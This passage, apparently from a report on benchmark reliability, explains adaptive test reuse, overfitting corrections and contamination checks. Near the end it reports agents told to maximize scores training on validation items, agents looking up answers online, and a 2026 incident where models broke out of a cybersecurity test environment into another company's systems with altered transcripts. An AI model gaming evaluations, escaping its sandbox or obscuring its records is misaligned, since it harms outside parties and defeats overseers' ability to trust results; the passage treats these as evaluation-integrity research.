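The Ladder suits a competition, where only the best score matters. A developer who wants to check many different ideas needs answers about all of them. For this, Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout. The developer has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For a language model, the training set could be a collection of practice items from the same source as the test. For each question, such as "how accurate is this variant?", the program takes these steps:

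1. Calculate the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, for example 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training-set answer.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout answer with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

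In step 3 the developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree. Step 4 reveals more, so the program limits how often it happens. The noise gives the procedure differential privacy, a property researchers first developed to protect personal records. With this property, replacing any one item in the holdout would barely change the probability of any reply, so the developer can't use the replies to fit particular items.

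The number of questions a developer can test on the holdout grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of times the developer overfits stays below roughly the square of that size. Checks that confirm the training result therefore use up almost none of the holdout's capacity. In the simulation with 10,000 meaningless attributes, Thresholdout's estimate of the classifier's accuracy was within the algorithm's threshold of the true 50%. When 20 of the attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

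The theorem requires a holdout of about 55 million items for a developer who wants to ask 100 questions, allow for ten cases of overfitting, and have every answer be within 5 points with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 items. A developer who chooses practical settings therefore relies more on simulations than on the theorem. The method also assumes that the items are independent draws and that nobody can look at the holdout or query it by another route.

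A simpler version adds noise to every score and needs no training set. Smith gives its error as about k^(1/4)/√n. Another old remedy is to divide the test into k parts and use each once. The table gives each method's rough worst-case error for a test of 10,000 items. The figures leave out constants, so how they grow is more reliable than their exact values.

| Method | Error grows as | 100 models (points) | 1,000 models (points) |
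|---|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance, exact scores | √(log k / n) | 2 | 3 |
| Adaptive choices, exact scores | √(k / n) | 10 | 32 |
| Adaptive choices, new part of the test each time | √(k log k / n) | 21 | 83 |
| Adaptive choices, noise in every score | k^(1/4) / √n | 3 | 6 |
| Adaptive choices, Ladder (best score only) | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 8 | 9 |

Adding noise to each score makes it slightly less precise, but it keeps the developer from learning enough about the test items to overfit them. The series of scores as a whole is therefore more accurate.

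### Whether a Bayesian needs a correction

Many Bayesians would say that these corrections are unnecessary because, under the likelihood principle, a model's answers are the same evidence whether the developer tested one model or a hundred.

A Bayesian does not need to count the comparisons, because the analysis already adjusts each score toward the average. Suppose the true rates of a developer's variants are spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same size as the standard error of a score. The best estimate of any variant's true rate is then halfway between 60% and its score, so a winner that scores 68% has an estimated true rate of 64%. This estimate is correct on average whether the winner was chosen from 10 variants or 1,000, because more extreme scores are adjusted by more. If the variants were tested on the same items, the analysis also needs the item term from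 the hierarchical model described earlier.

The argument requires the Bayesian to use all the relevant data. If the developer reveals only the winning score, the evidence is "the best of ten variants got this score", which has a different likelihood. For a single model, a score of 130 out of 200 favors a true rate of 70% over 55% by about 19 to 1. If 130 is instead the best score among ten equally able variants whose errors correlate at 0.8, the expected best score is about 115 if their true rate is 55% and about 144 if it is 70%. A result of 130 is midway between these, and the likelihood ratio falls to roughly 1. A reader who doesn't know how many variants the developer tried also needs a prior for that number.

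The prior can also be wrong. Suppose the variants' true rates vary by only 1 point, but the Bayesian still assumes 3.5. The estimate for a variant picked at random is still right on average, because its score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the estimate is about 2.4 points too high for the best of ten variants and about 3.9 for the best of 100, because choosing the top score favors the variants whose estimates the wrong prior inflates most. With a flat prior, the estimate equals the score, so all of the original bias returns.

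Adaptive questions make the problem harder, and Elder studied them in two papers. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2017) argues that the most pessimistic bounds are unrealistic because they allow the person asking the questions to know the true population already, while the person holding the data has only a sample. Elder instead gives both people the same correct prior and has the data holder answer with the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible true answers weighted by their posterior probabilities.

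Reporting the posterior mean defeats the coin-toss attack. Suppose the 200 true-or-false items come from a bank of 20,000, and the answers to the rest are equally likely to be true or false. The majority-vote submission gets 130 of the 200 right, which an ordinary leaderboard would report as 65%. It can be expected to get half of the other 19,800 right, so its posterior mean score for the whole bank is 50.15%.

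A correct prior does not always make the estimates accurate. In one of Elder's examples, a hidden rule determines all the labels, and the data holder's sample narrows the possible rules to two, which disagree on half of all cases. If an analyst asks how accurate one of these rules is, the true accuracy is either 50% or 100%, but the posterior mean is 75%, which is wrong by 25 points either way. An analyst can find this question by first asking other questions that reveal what the data holder knows.

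Adding noise to the answers fixes that example, but Elder constructs a harder one from error-correcting codes. In it, no method that bases its answer only on the posterior mean can stay accurate for more than about n⁴ log n adaptive questions, whereas it could answer exponentially many if they were fixed in advance. Still, someone who reported "50% or 100%, equally likely" would not have misled anyone. A single number fails because a questioner who adapts to earlier answers can target whatever the data holder is least sure of, where any single number will be a poor answer.

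The second paper, *Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity* (Elder, 2017), gives a positive result for data that fall into a fixed set of categories. It uses a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for unknown proportions that works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. In this setting, answering adaptive questions with the posterior mean is as accurate, up to constant factors, as answering questions fixed in advance, without adding noise or hiding any information.

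With two categories, right and wrong, the analyst starts with one imaginary answer of each kind and adds the 120 right and 80 wrong answers from the test. The posterior mean is 121/202, or 59.9%. Elder proves that the remaining uncertainty is no wider than that of a bell curve with variance 1/(4 × 202 + 2), a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With more categories, a similar limit holds for every possible question at once, so it doesn't matter how the analyst chooses among them. The limit holds because the posterior mean is stable, with each new observation moving it by at most about 1/n. In the example with the hidden rule, a single observation can move it a long way.

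Both results assume that the prior is correct, and Elder does not expect researchers to write down accurate priors for every problem. For benchmark scores, the Bayesian argument seems to best support publishing the scores of all the variants and shrinking the highest ones toward the average. It does not justify treating a single winning score as if it had not been selected.

### How developers select in practice

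Companies have selected from private test results on a large scale. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by people's votes on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private variants there and choose which results to publish. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4.

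If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer's result would be about two standard errors too high on average. The real variants surely differed, so part of the winner's lead may have been real. This bias can occur without a fixed set of test items, since the votes come from users' own questions. It does not affect votes cast after the company has chosen a variant.

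Developers also select among prompts. Automatic tools now try many combinations of instructions and worked examples on the same model and keep whichever scores best. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method for reporting results after such a search. SIREN takes the tool's shortlist of prompts and evaluates it on items that were not used in the search. It splits these items in half at random, uses one half to weight each shortlisted prompt, and uses the other half to measure the weighted average score. It repeats this over ten splits and averages the results. The error bars account for chance variation in both the weights and the final scores.

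Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with two search tools and four search budgets. The table shows by how many percentage points the results from three ways of reporting exceeded a common reference value.

| Questions and search tool | Best prompt, chosen and scored on the same items | Best prompt, chosen on one half and scored on the other | SIREN |
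|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column overstates the bias because its reference is the value that SIREN's weighting rule is designed to estimate. Under that rule, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt may really be better than that average, so some of its lead may not be bias. The difference between the first two columns is a fairer measure, and it is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row. This may still be slightly too large, because choosing on half the items gives a weaker prompt.

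A bias of under a point can still matter when the gains are small. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each method agreed with the reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. With random search on mathematics, the best-prompt score agreed in 21 of 44 cases and SIREN in 42. With DSPy on law, both agreed in 40. These counts use the same reference, so they favor SIREN for the same reason.

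Self-improving systems add the adaptive problem because an AI agent proposes changes, tests them on a benchmark and builds on those that pass. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* separates three causes of false promotions, or accepted changes that do not help. The agent picks the best of several candidates in each round, it tests over many rounds, and its later candidates depend on earlier results from the same items. The first two would cause errors even if every test used new items, and standard corrections for multiple tests address them.

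The paper's method, REUSE, handles all three by revealing to the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any. It then uses the same kind of counting argument as the Ladder. If the agent has K candidates per round and p of the rounds before round t ended in an acceptance, there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose those p rounds. REUSE divides an overall error limit, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that any of these histories could produce.

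Each comparison uses only the items on which the old and new systems differ. In the earlier example, the successor won 24 of these and the old model won 12. If neither model were better, the successor would do at least this well 3.3% of the time, so the result would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. With an overall limit of 5% and eight candidates in the first round, REUSE allows each comparison about a 0.16% chance of error and reserves part of that for estimating the size of the improvement. If it reserves half, a candidate passes only if a result at least as good as its own would occur about 0.08% of the time or less when neither model is better. REUSE requires stronger evidence in later rounds.

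In the experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 items, and the researchers ran every method 30 times at each size. They judged the accepted changes on 50,000 other examples. With 2,000 items, accepting the best candidate whenever it scored higher led to 75 false promotions out of about 390. The worst method had 89, or 20.7% of its promotions, and REUSE had none out of about 96.

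However, the false promotions did little harm to the final result. Accepting the best candidate improved true accuracy by 7.04 points, and REUSE improved it by 7.02. The reused items overstated the 7.04-point gain by only 0.43 points. REUSE is therefore more useful to someone who needs to trust each accepted change than to someone who only wants a better final system.

The experiment also doesn't show that the correction for adaptive choices was necessary. A standard method that ignored adaptivity and divided the 5% error limit equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons made no false promotions either. With 2,000 items it was so strict that it gained only 2.35 points, but with 10,000 it gained 6.90, close to the 7.19 for REUSE. Much of REUSE's advantage on the smaller test probably comes from using more of its error limit in the early rounds, when improvements are large and easy to detect.

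## Judging whether a much-used benchmark has been overfitted

If the worst-case bounds for adaptive reuse described normal practice, the most popular benchmarks would have become useless long ago. In ImageNet, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and researchers have used the same 50,000 test images for years to tune their models. By the √(k/n) rule, 5,000 adaptive tests on those images could inflate a score by about 32 points. Accuracy rose by only 26 points between AlexNet in 2012 and the best model of 2018, so in principle all of that progress could have been overfitting, meaning gains on the test images that do not carry over to new images of the same kind.

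### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

The direct way to check a benchmark for overfitting is to test old models on new items. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues first did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They chose it partly because its makers had documented how they picked the images from a larger collection that still had unused images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) added ImageNet and tested models from a decade of research on new test sets for both benchmarks.

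Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, enough to keep random error to about 1 point, so chance could not explain the drops. Either developers had overfitted to the old images or the new ones were harder.

One model's drop is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but comparing many models can help. Later models lost the least, and the rankings hardly changed. If overfitting had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same test. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model lost 10.7 points and AlexNet lost 12.5.

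Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1. This pattern is not evidence that newer models were more robust, because scores near a ceiling also produce it. Close to 100%, a small gain in points can reflect a large gain in ability. Recht and colleagues found that the relationship was closer to a straight line on a bell-curve scale, where going from 50% to 84% counts as the same step as going from 84% to 98%. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main results scored between 0.42 and 0.47 of a step lower on the new test than on the old one. On ImageNet the drop was about 0.32 for the oldest models and 0.36 for the best, a difference of roughly 1 point of accuracy. Years of tuning therefore seem to have added little or no overfitting.

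The comparison also cannot rule out that tuning on the test set inflated every model's score by the same few points, since old and new models would then look equally affected. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this.

The researchers favor the explanation that the new images were harder, and they showed how easily this can happen. For ImageNet, at least ten paid online workers judged each candidate image. Its selection frequency was the share who picked it as an example of its category. The researchers then built three test sets from the same candidates. Models scored 2 points higher than on the old test when the images were those workers picked most often, 3 points lower when at least 70% of workers had picked each image, and 12 points lower when the images matched the old test's selection frequencies. All three sets had correct labels, so the choice of which correctly labeled images to include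 moved scores by 14 points.

The drop on the matched set is puzzling, because its average selection frequency was 73%, slightly higher than the 71% for the old images, so it should have been no harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the matching itself. A selection frequency based on a few workers is a noisy estimate, so matching on it can leave the two sets unequal in difficulty. Suppose that workers pick clear images 90% of the time and doubtful ones 60% of the time, and that three-quarters of the old images are clear but only a quarter of the new candidates are. An image picked by 8 of 10 workers then has an 83% chance of being clear if it comes from the old test, but only a 35% chance if it comes from the new candidates. Matching the two groups at 8 out of 10 would therefore make the new test harder.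 A drop on a rebuilt test is weak evidence of overfitting unless the builders can show that the new items are equally hard.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests largely avoid this problem because the organizers normally split one set of items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

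The researchers found little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, private scores closely followed public ones. Any effect among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, was typically under 1 point. A stricter analysis found possible traces of overfitting. For each submission in the four largest accuracy contests, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce a gap between public and private scores at least as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as overfitting would predict. But some of these contests had hundreds of thousands of test items, so even a trivial gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

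The exceptions matter more to someone with a small test, such as the 200-item one, because some of them involved tests about as small. One contest had 90 public items, another had 209, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. In other exceptions, the data was not split randomly, and contestants could exploit the difference between the two parts.

Kaggle also discourages overfitting, since only the private score determines the final result. Blum and Hardt note that Kaggle limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Some contestants overfit anyway. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest about detecting the Higgs boson. The team at the top of the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. A fall in rank can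 be due to chance when scores are close, but this team's public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores still generally move together, though with considerable variation.

### Tuning directly on the test

In a contest, nobody knows exactly how much each person tuned their model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, controlled the amount of tuning by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each model design, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then selected the combination that did best on separate validation items and the one that did best on the test itself, and compared the test scores of the two.

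On CIFAR-10, choosing settings by their test scores raised those scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. On MRPC, a much smaller benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it raised them by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The effect was small on CIFAR-10 partly because both selection methods chose the same settings in 48% of runs. Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the settings with the best test score can never score lower on the test than those chosen by the other method.

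Rankings barely changed, but only because every design was tuned the same way. On MRPC, with settings chosen on the validation items, DeBERTa-v3-small ranked first at 86.2% and RoBERTa-base second at 86.0%. Choosing settings on the test items raised RoBERTa-base to 87.1%, so it would have ranked first if its developer alone had done this.

The experiment covers a mild form of reuse. Random search does not use earlier scores to choose later trials, and 30 trials by one team are far fewer than a research community makes over several years.

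### Why there was so little overfitting

Whether these results apply to another benchmark depends on what prevented overfitting. One possible reason is that models make similar errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. If chance raises or lowers the models' scores together, choosing the highest-scoring model overfits less to the test set.

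Mania and colleagues calculated how many models developers could test on ImageNet while keeping every score within 1 point of its true value, at 95% confidence. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for the similarity between models raises this about fourfold. Both figures apply only to models chosen in advance. A developer who reacts to exact scores could arrive at any of 2.5 billion models by the third test, because a score on 50,000 images has 50,001 possible values. Similarity also reduces selection bias but does not remove it. If two models agree 85% of the time, the correlation between their results is roughly 0.6, which would reduce the best score's excess over its true value by a little over a third.

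The number of possible answers may also limit overfitting. A random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but only once in 1,000 on ImageNet, so each ImageNet score gives less information about the correct answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of tests needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points with 5,000 tests, while the general rule allows 32.

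That attack used an existing model to narrow each image down to its two most likely categories, which removes much of the protection. Having multiple possible answers also cannot explain why Kaggle contests with only two, such as telling dogs from cats, showed little overfitting.

Recht and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had protected the image benchmarks from overfitting by responding only to clear gains, as if using the Ladder, or had tried only a narrow range of models.

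### Methods that fit in a short message

A further possibility is that successful methods have short descriptions. A developer may see thousands of scores, but if the winning method fits in a sentence, the counting argument behind the Ladder applies, because there are only so many such sentences. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start afresh with no memory of earlier results. The experiment had three steps:

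1. An explorer agent tried training methods for up to several hundred rounds and saw only a score on the validation items.
2. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarized the method in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32.
3. A third agent received only the summary and the training data, and built a model without any access to the validation items.

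All three were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The eight datasets included census records, images, film reviews and text for language modelling. A typical summary gave the network type, layer sizes and learning rate.

The third agent matched 38 of the 41 best-so-far models to within 5%, regardless of summary length. Without a summary, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried information. In one language-modelling run, the method still worked after compression to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8.

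The 5% tolerance is generous because at 94% accuracy it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, more than the typical overfitting on Kaggle. Better evidence comes from a further set of items that no agent saw. The explorers' scores on these items stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

The mathematical guarantee from a short summary is also weak. For a summary of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it limits the error to about 20 points with 5,000 validation items. With 200 items the limit is 98 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee also covers only the model built from the summary, not the explorer's own model.

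In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. This one-bit feedback worked as well as exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. It also gives a stronger guarantee, which covers the explorer's own models. With limits of 50 tests and seven improvements fixed in advance, the error margins on the five classification datasets were 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps were at most 1.9. The same limits on a 200-item test would give a margin of about 23 points. The agents made progress without exact scores, but this doesn't show that human developers ignore them.

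Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximize validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation items and answers. On several datasets they also used fewer validation items or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen items. The researchers flagged a checkpoint as suspect if an agent with a 128-token summary scored more than 5% below the explorer. This test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

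The test may work less well on ordinary overfitting, because these agents had trained their models on the validation items, which is much cruder than reacting to scores and leaves larger gaps. The experiment also changed the instructions, the access and often the data together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. All of these experiments depend on the assumption that the agent had not memorized the validation items before it started.

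### When there are several ways to be best

The explorers had one score to improve, but many benchmarks for language models report a score for each of several tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting several scores can undo the protection that comes from announcing only improvements.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. Model A scores 90% and 10% on them, model B scores 60% on both, and model C scores 10% and 90%. If the models are submitted in that order and only the average score counts, C sets no record and its developer learns little. But C is the best model so far for someone who cares only about the second task. With more tasks, a model has more ways to be best, so more submissions produce useful feedback.

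Their theorem concerns a leaderboard that reports only the best score so far, under whatever weighting of the tasks a user requests. For a fixed number of tasks, the number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a single score. But it also grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With k submissions and about log k tasks, up to a constant factor, √k items are needed. The best known methods need no more than that to answer any series of k adaptive questions, so reporting only the best score no longer helps. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. The same problem arises if the leaderboard names only the winner, without a score.

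This is also a worst case, so Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four real benchmarks with five to ten tasks or categories each. They built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. With single-score feedback, they saw a router's overall score only if it set a record. With multi-criteria feedback, they saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. They then combined the promising routers by majority vote and submitted the result, which they called a false winner if it beat all the real models on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

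| Benchmark | False winners, multi-criteria feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No combined router came first on the held-out items in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The single-score results are also poor because any improvement counted in this version, however small. Requiring a gain of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities reduced false winners to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with several criteria. Responding only to clear gains therefore protects a single ranking much better than a set of rankings.

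Allouah and Duchi say that ordinary development may not resemble their attack, which made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks, nearly all of them random. Nobody has yet established which task scores guide real developers or whether the resulting gains carry over to new items. Allouah and Duchi's results are compatible with those of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents tried to improve one measure at a time.

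### Signs of a higher risk

Most of the reassuring evidence about overfitting comes from tests with thousands of items. The same selection process produces errors about 16 times larger on 200 items than on 50,000, so an inflation of 0.1 percentage points on the larger test would be about 1.6 points on the smaller one. That is about three extra correct answers out of 200, enough to change the likelihood ratio between accuracies of 55% and 70% by a factor of about seven.

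The answer format also affects how easily a benchmark can be overfitted. True-or-false questions are the easiest to overfit, and four-option questions are not much harder if existing models can already rule out two of the options. Open-ended questions are harder to overfit because they have more possible answers.

The risk of overfitting also depends on what feedback developers received. A rounded overall score reveals little about the test data, task scores reveal more, and item-by-item results reveal the most. Publishing item-by-item results makes overfitting easier, but it also allows paired comparisons between models.

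A Kaggle contestant who overfits the public items risks losing on the private ones. Many AI leaderboards have no private ranking, and a high public score is commercially valuable in itself. Even when a contest has a private ranking, Chaibub Neto and colleagues warn that someone might deliberately overfit the public one to discourage rivals from entering a final submission.

Results from automated search are harder to interpret. Agents that saw only scores and had neutral instructions ran for hundreds of rounds without noticeable overfitting. But software can also make thousands of random submissions that no person would bother with, and an agent told to maximize a score may train on any test items it can read. Judging an automated search therefore requires knowing how many submissions it made, what feedback it received and what its instructions were. Several hundred rounds against a single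 score on 50,000 items would be little cause for concern. If the same agent could read item-by-item results on the 200-item test, several of its 120 right answers could easily come from overfitting.

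## Checking whether the model has already seen the test

Developers overfit to a test by reacting to its scores, but contamination can happen without anyone looking at a score, because the answers can reach a model through its training data or while it is taking the test. Contamination can also raise scores much more than overfitting does. Choosing the best of 100 similar variants adds about 4 points to a score on the 200-item test, while a model that has memorized the answer key could go from 60% to 100%.

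### Five routes to the answers

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by what would prevent it. A model can get information about an answer during the test run or earlier, in training. Information from training can be about the item itself, the material the item is based on, an outcome that became known later, or the general pattern the item follows.

| Route | Harmless example | What closes it |
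|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A web page lists a pub quiz with its answers, and a crawler copies the page into the training data | Keeping the items private, or removing them from the training data |
| Its source material | A new, private quiz asks what a set of bird-migration data implies, and the model has read the published study that the data came from | Tracking where each item comes from, and writing items that combine several sources |
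| Its later outcome | A forecasting test asks who will win a football league, and the model's training data includes the result | Asking only about things that were unsettled when the training data ended |
| Its pattern | A newly written problem about sharing apples has the same structure as thousands in the training data | Changing names and numbers, or generating new versions, and seeing whether the score holds |
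| The test run | A coding agent finds the official fix in the project's version history | Removing such files, cutting off the network and reading the transcripts |

Keeping a benchmark private closes only the first route, because the remedy in each row leaves the route in the next row open. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the first two routes by whether privacy would have prevented the exposure, so a translated or reworded copy of an item on a web forum counts as the item itself.

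Whether exposure counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the bird quiz is meant to test reasoning from data, a model that has memorized the study's conclusions has skipped the reasoning. But reading the study is a legitimate way to learn about birds, so exposure is not a problem if the quiz is meant to test that knowledge. The hardest case is a familiar pattern, because the model really can answer new items of that kind. The score may be accurate for those items and still be misleading about the ability that people infer from it.

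The last route contaminates a particular run rather than the benchmark itself. A model could answer the same 200 items without help one day and look up the answers the next because somebody had left web access on. A rerun can therefore be contaminated even if the first run was not.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test in the training data, which usually only the developer can do. *HRM-Text*, a report on two small language models, describes a common method:

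1. Split the test items and the training data into tokens.
2. Mark every token of an item that lies in a run of 13 tokens also found in the training data.
3. Group the items by the share of their tokens that are marked, for example under 20% and at least 80%.
4. Compare the model's scores on the groups.

A match shows that the test text was in the training data. The comparison in step 4 is meant to show whether this raised the model's score, which is harder to establish because questions that appear all over the web may also be the easy ones. The result can also depend on how many consecutive tokens must match. For the larger of its two models, *HRM-Text* (2026) reports a statistically significant effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, with runs of 13 tokens but not with runs of 20. Developers using such methods have reached quite different conclusions. *How Much Can We Forget about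 Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the developers of Llama 3 estimated gains of up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another, while the GPT-4 report found very little effect overall.

Finding no match is weak evidence that the data is clean. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that restate a test item in different words. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried, including several that leading developers have described, would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.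 They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed this.

These duplicates may not all be leaks. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without ever seeing MBPP. To find out whether such data inflates scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training, but it did not rise on a related benchmark of detective stories. The model seems to have learned patterns shared by MuSR's items. However, it was close to guessing on the detective stories, so a real improvement might not have shown up there.

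Scores on the unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points in three models even with only 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the rate estimated for real data. This increase doesn't show how inflated published MuSR scores are, because the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data.

Benchmark makers can make the search easier by putting a unique string of characters, often called a canary string, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains it. If the string turns up in the training data, or the finished model can reproduce it, at least one document containing it got through, though that document might only discuss the string and include no test items. If the string does not turn up, the training data may still contain test items copied without it, since someone who pastes a question into a forum is unlikely to include the string.

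### Questioning the model

Other checks need no training data. One uses the order of the benchmark's items and requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The items are usually published in an arbitrary order, and a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable.

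This known rate of false alarms is an advantage over word matching, but the rate holds only if the order of the items is arbitrary. If the file sorts its items by topic, a model could assign a higher probability to that order without having seen it. A negative result does not rule out that the items leaked one at a time or in a shuffled copy. Many companies do not release the probabilities, so outsiders cannot run the check on their models.

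Testers can use a model's text output alone to check whether it reproduces test items it has not been shown. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, did this with base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the correct answer, none of which had been in the input. After finishing a programming problem, one model wrote the next four problems in the benchmark's order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original file. It is hard to see how the model could have done this without training on the file.

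Even this strict rule has an exception. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has seen one twin can write the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, including two that reproduced little else, and Qin and colleagues do not treat this as a leak. They also warn that finding no matches does not show that the training data was clean, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question.

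Filling in blanks is a weaker version of this check. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested 513 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A web search found 13.8% of them online with their answers. The researchers also hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and had six models fill it in. On average, the models restored enough of the text for 72.5% of questions to count as memorized. That figure is probably far too high, because the researchers assume the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero, when anyone can complete "Which of the ... is true?" without having seen the exam. The web search shows only that a question was available, not that a model had trained on it.

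### Reading the transcripts

None of these checks can detect answers that a model finds during the run, so to catch those the evaluator has to read the record of what the model did. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, now requires transcripts for every successful attempt on its public leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt scores zero if the agent finds the solution on the internet.

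If a transcript shows an agent opening a page with the solution, the agent had access to the answer. If the transcript shows no such lookup, that is good evidence that the agent did not look up the answer, provided that the record is complete. Angulo and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which the record was incomplete. Models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment into another company's systems, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. This single incident, in a test with relaxed safety settings, cannot show how common such behavior is, but it is a reason to monitor the boundary of the test environment separately when the model might be able to cross it.

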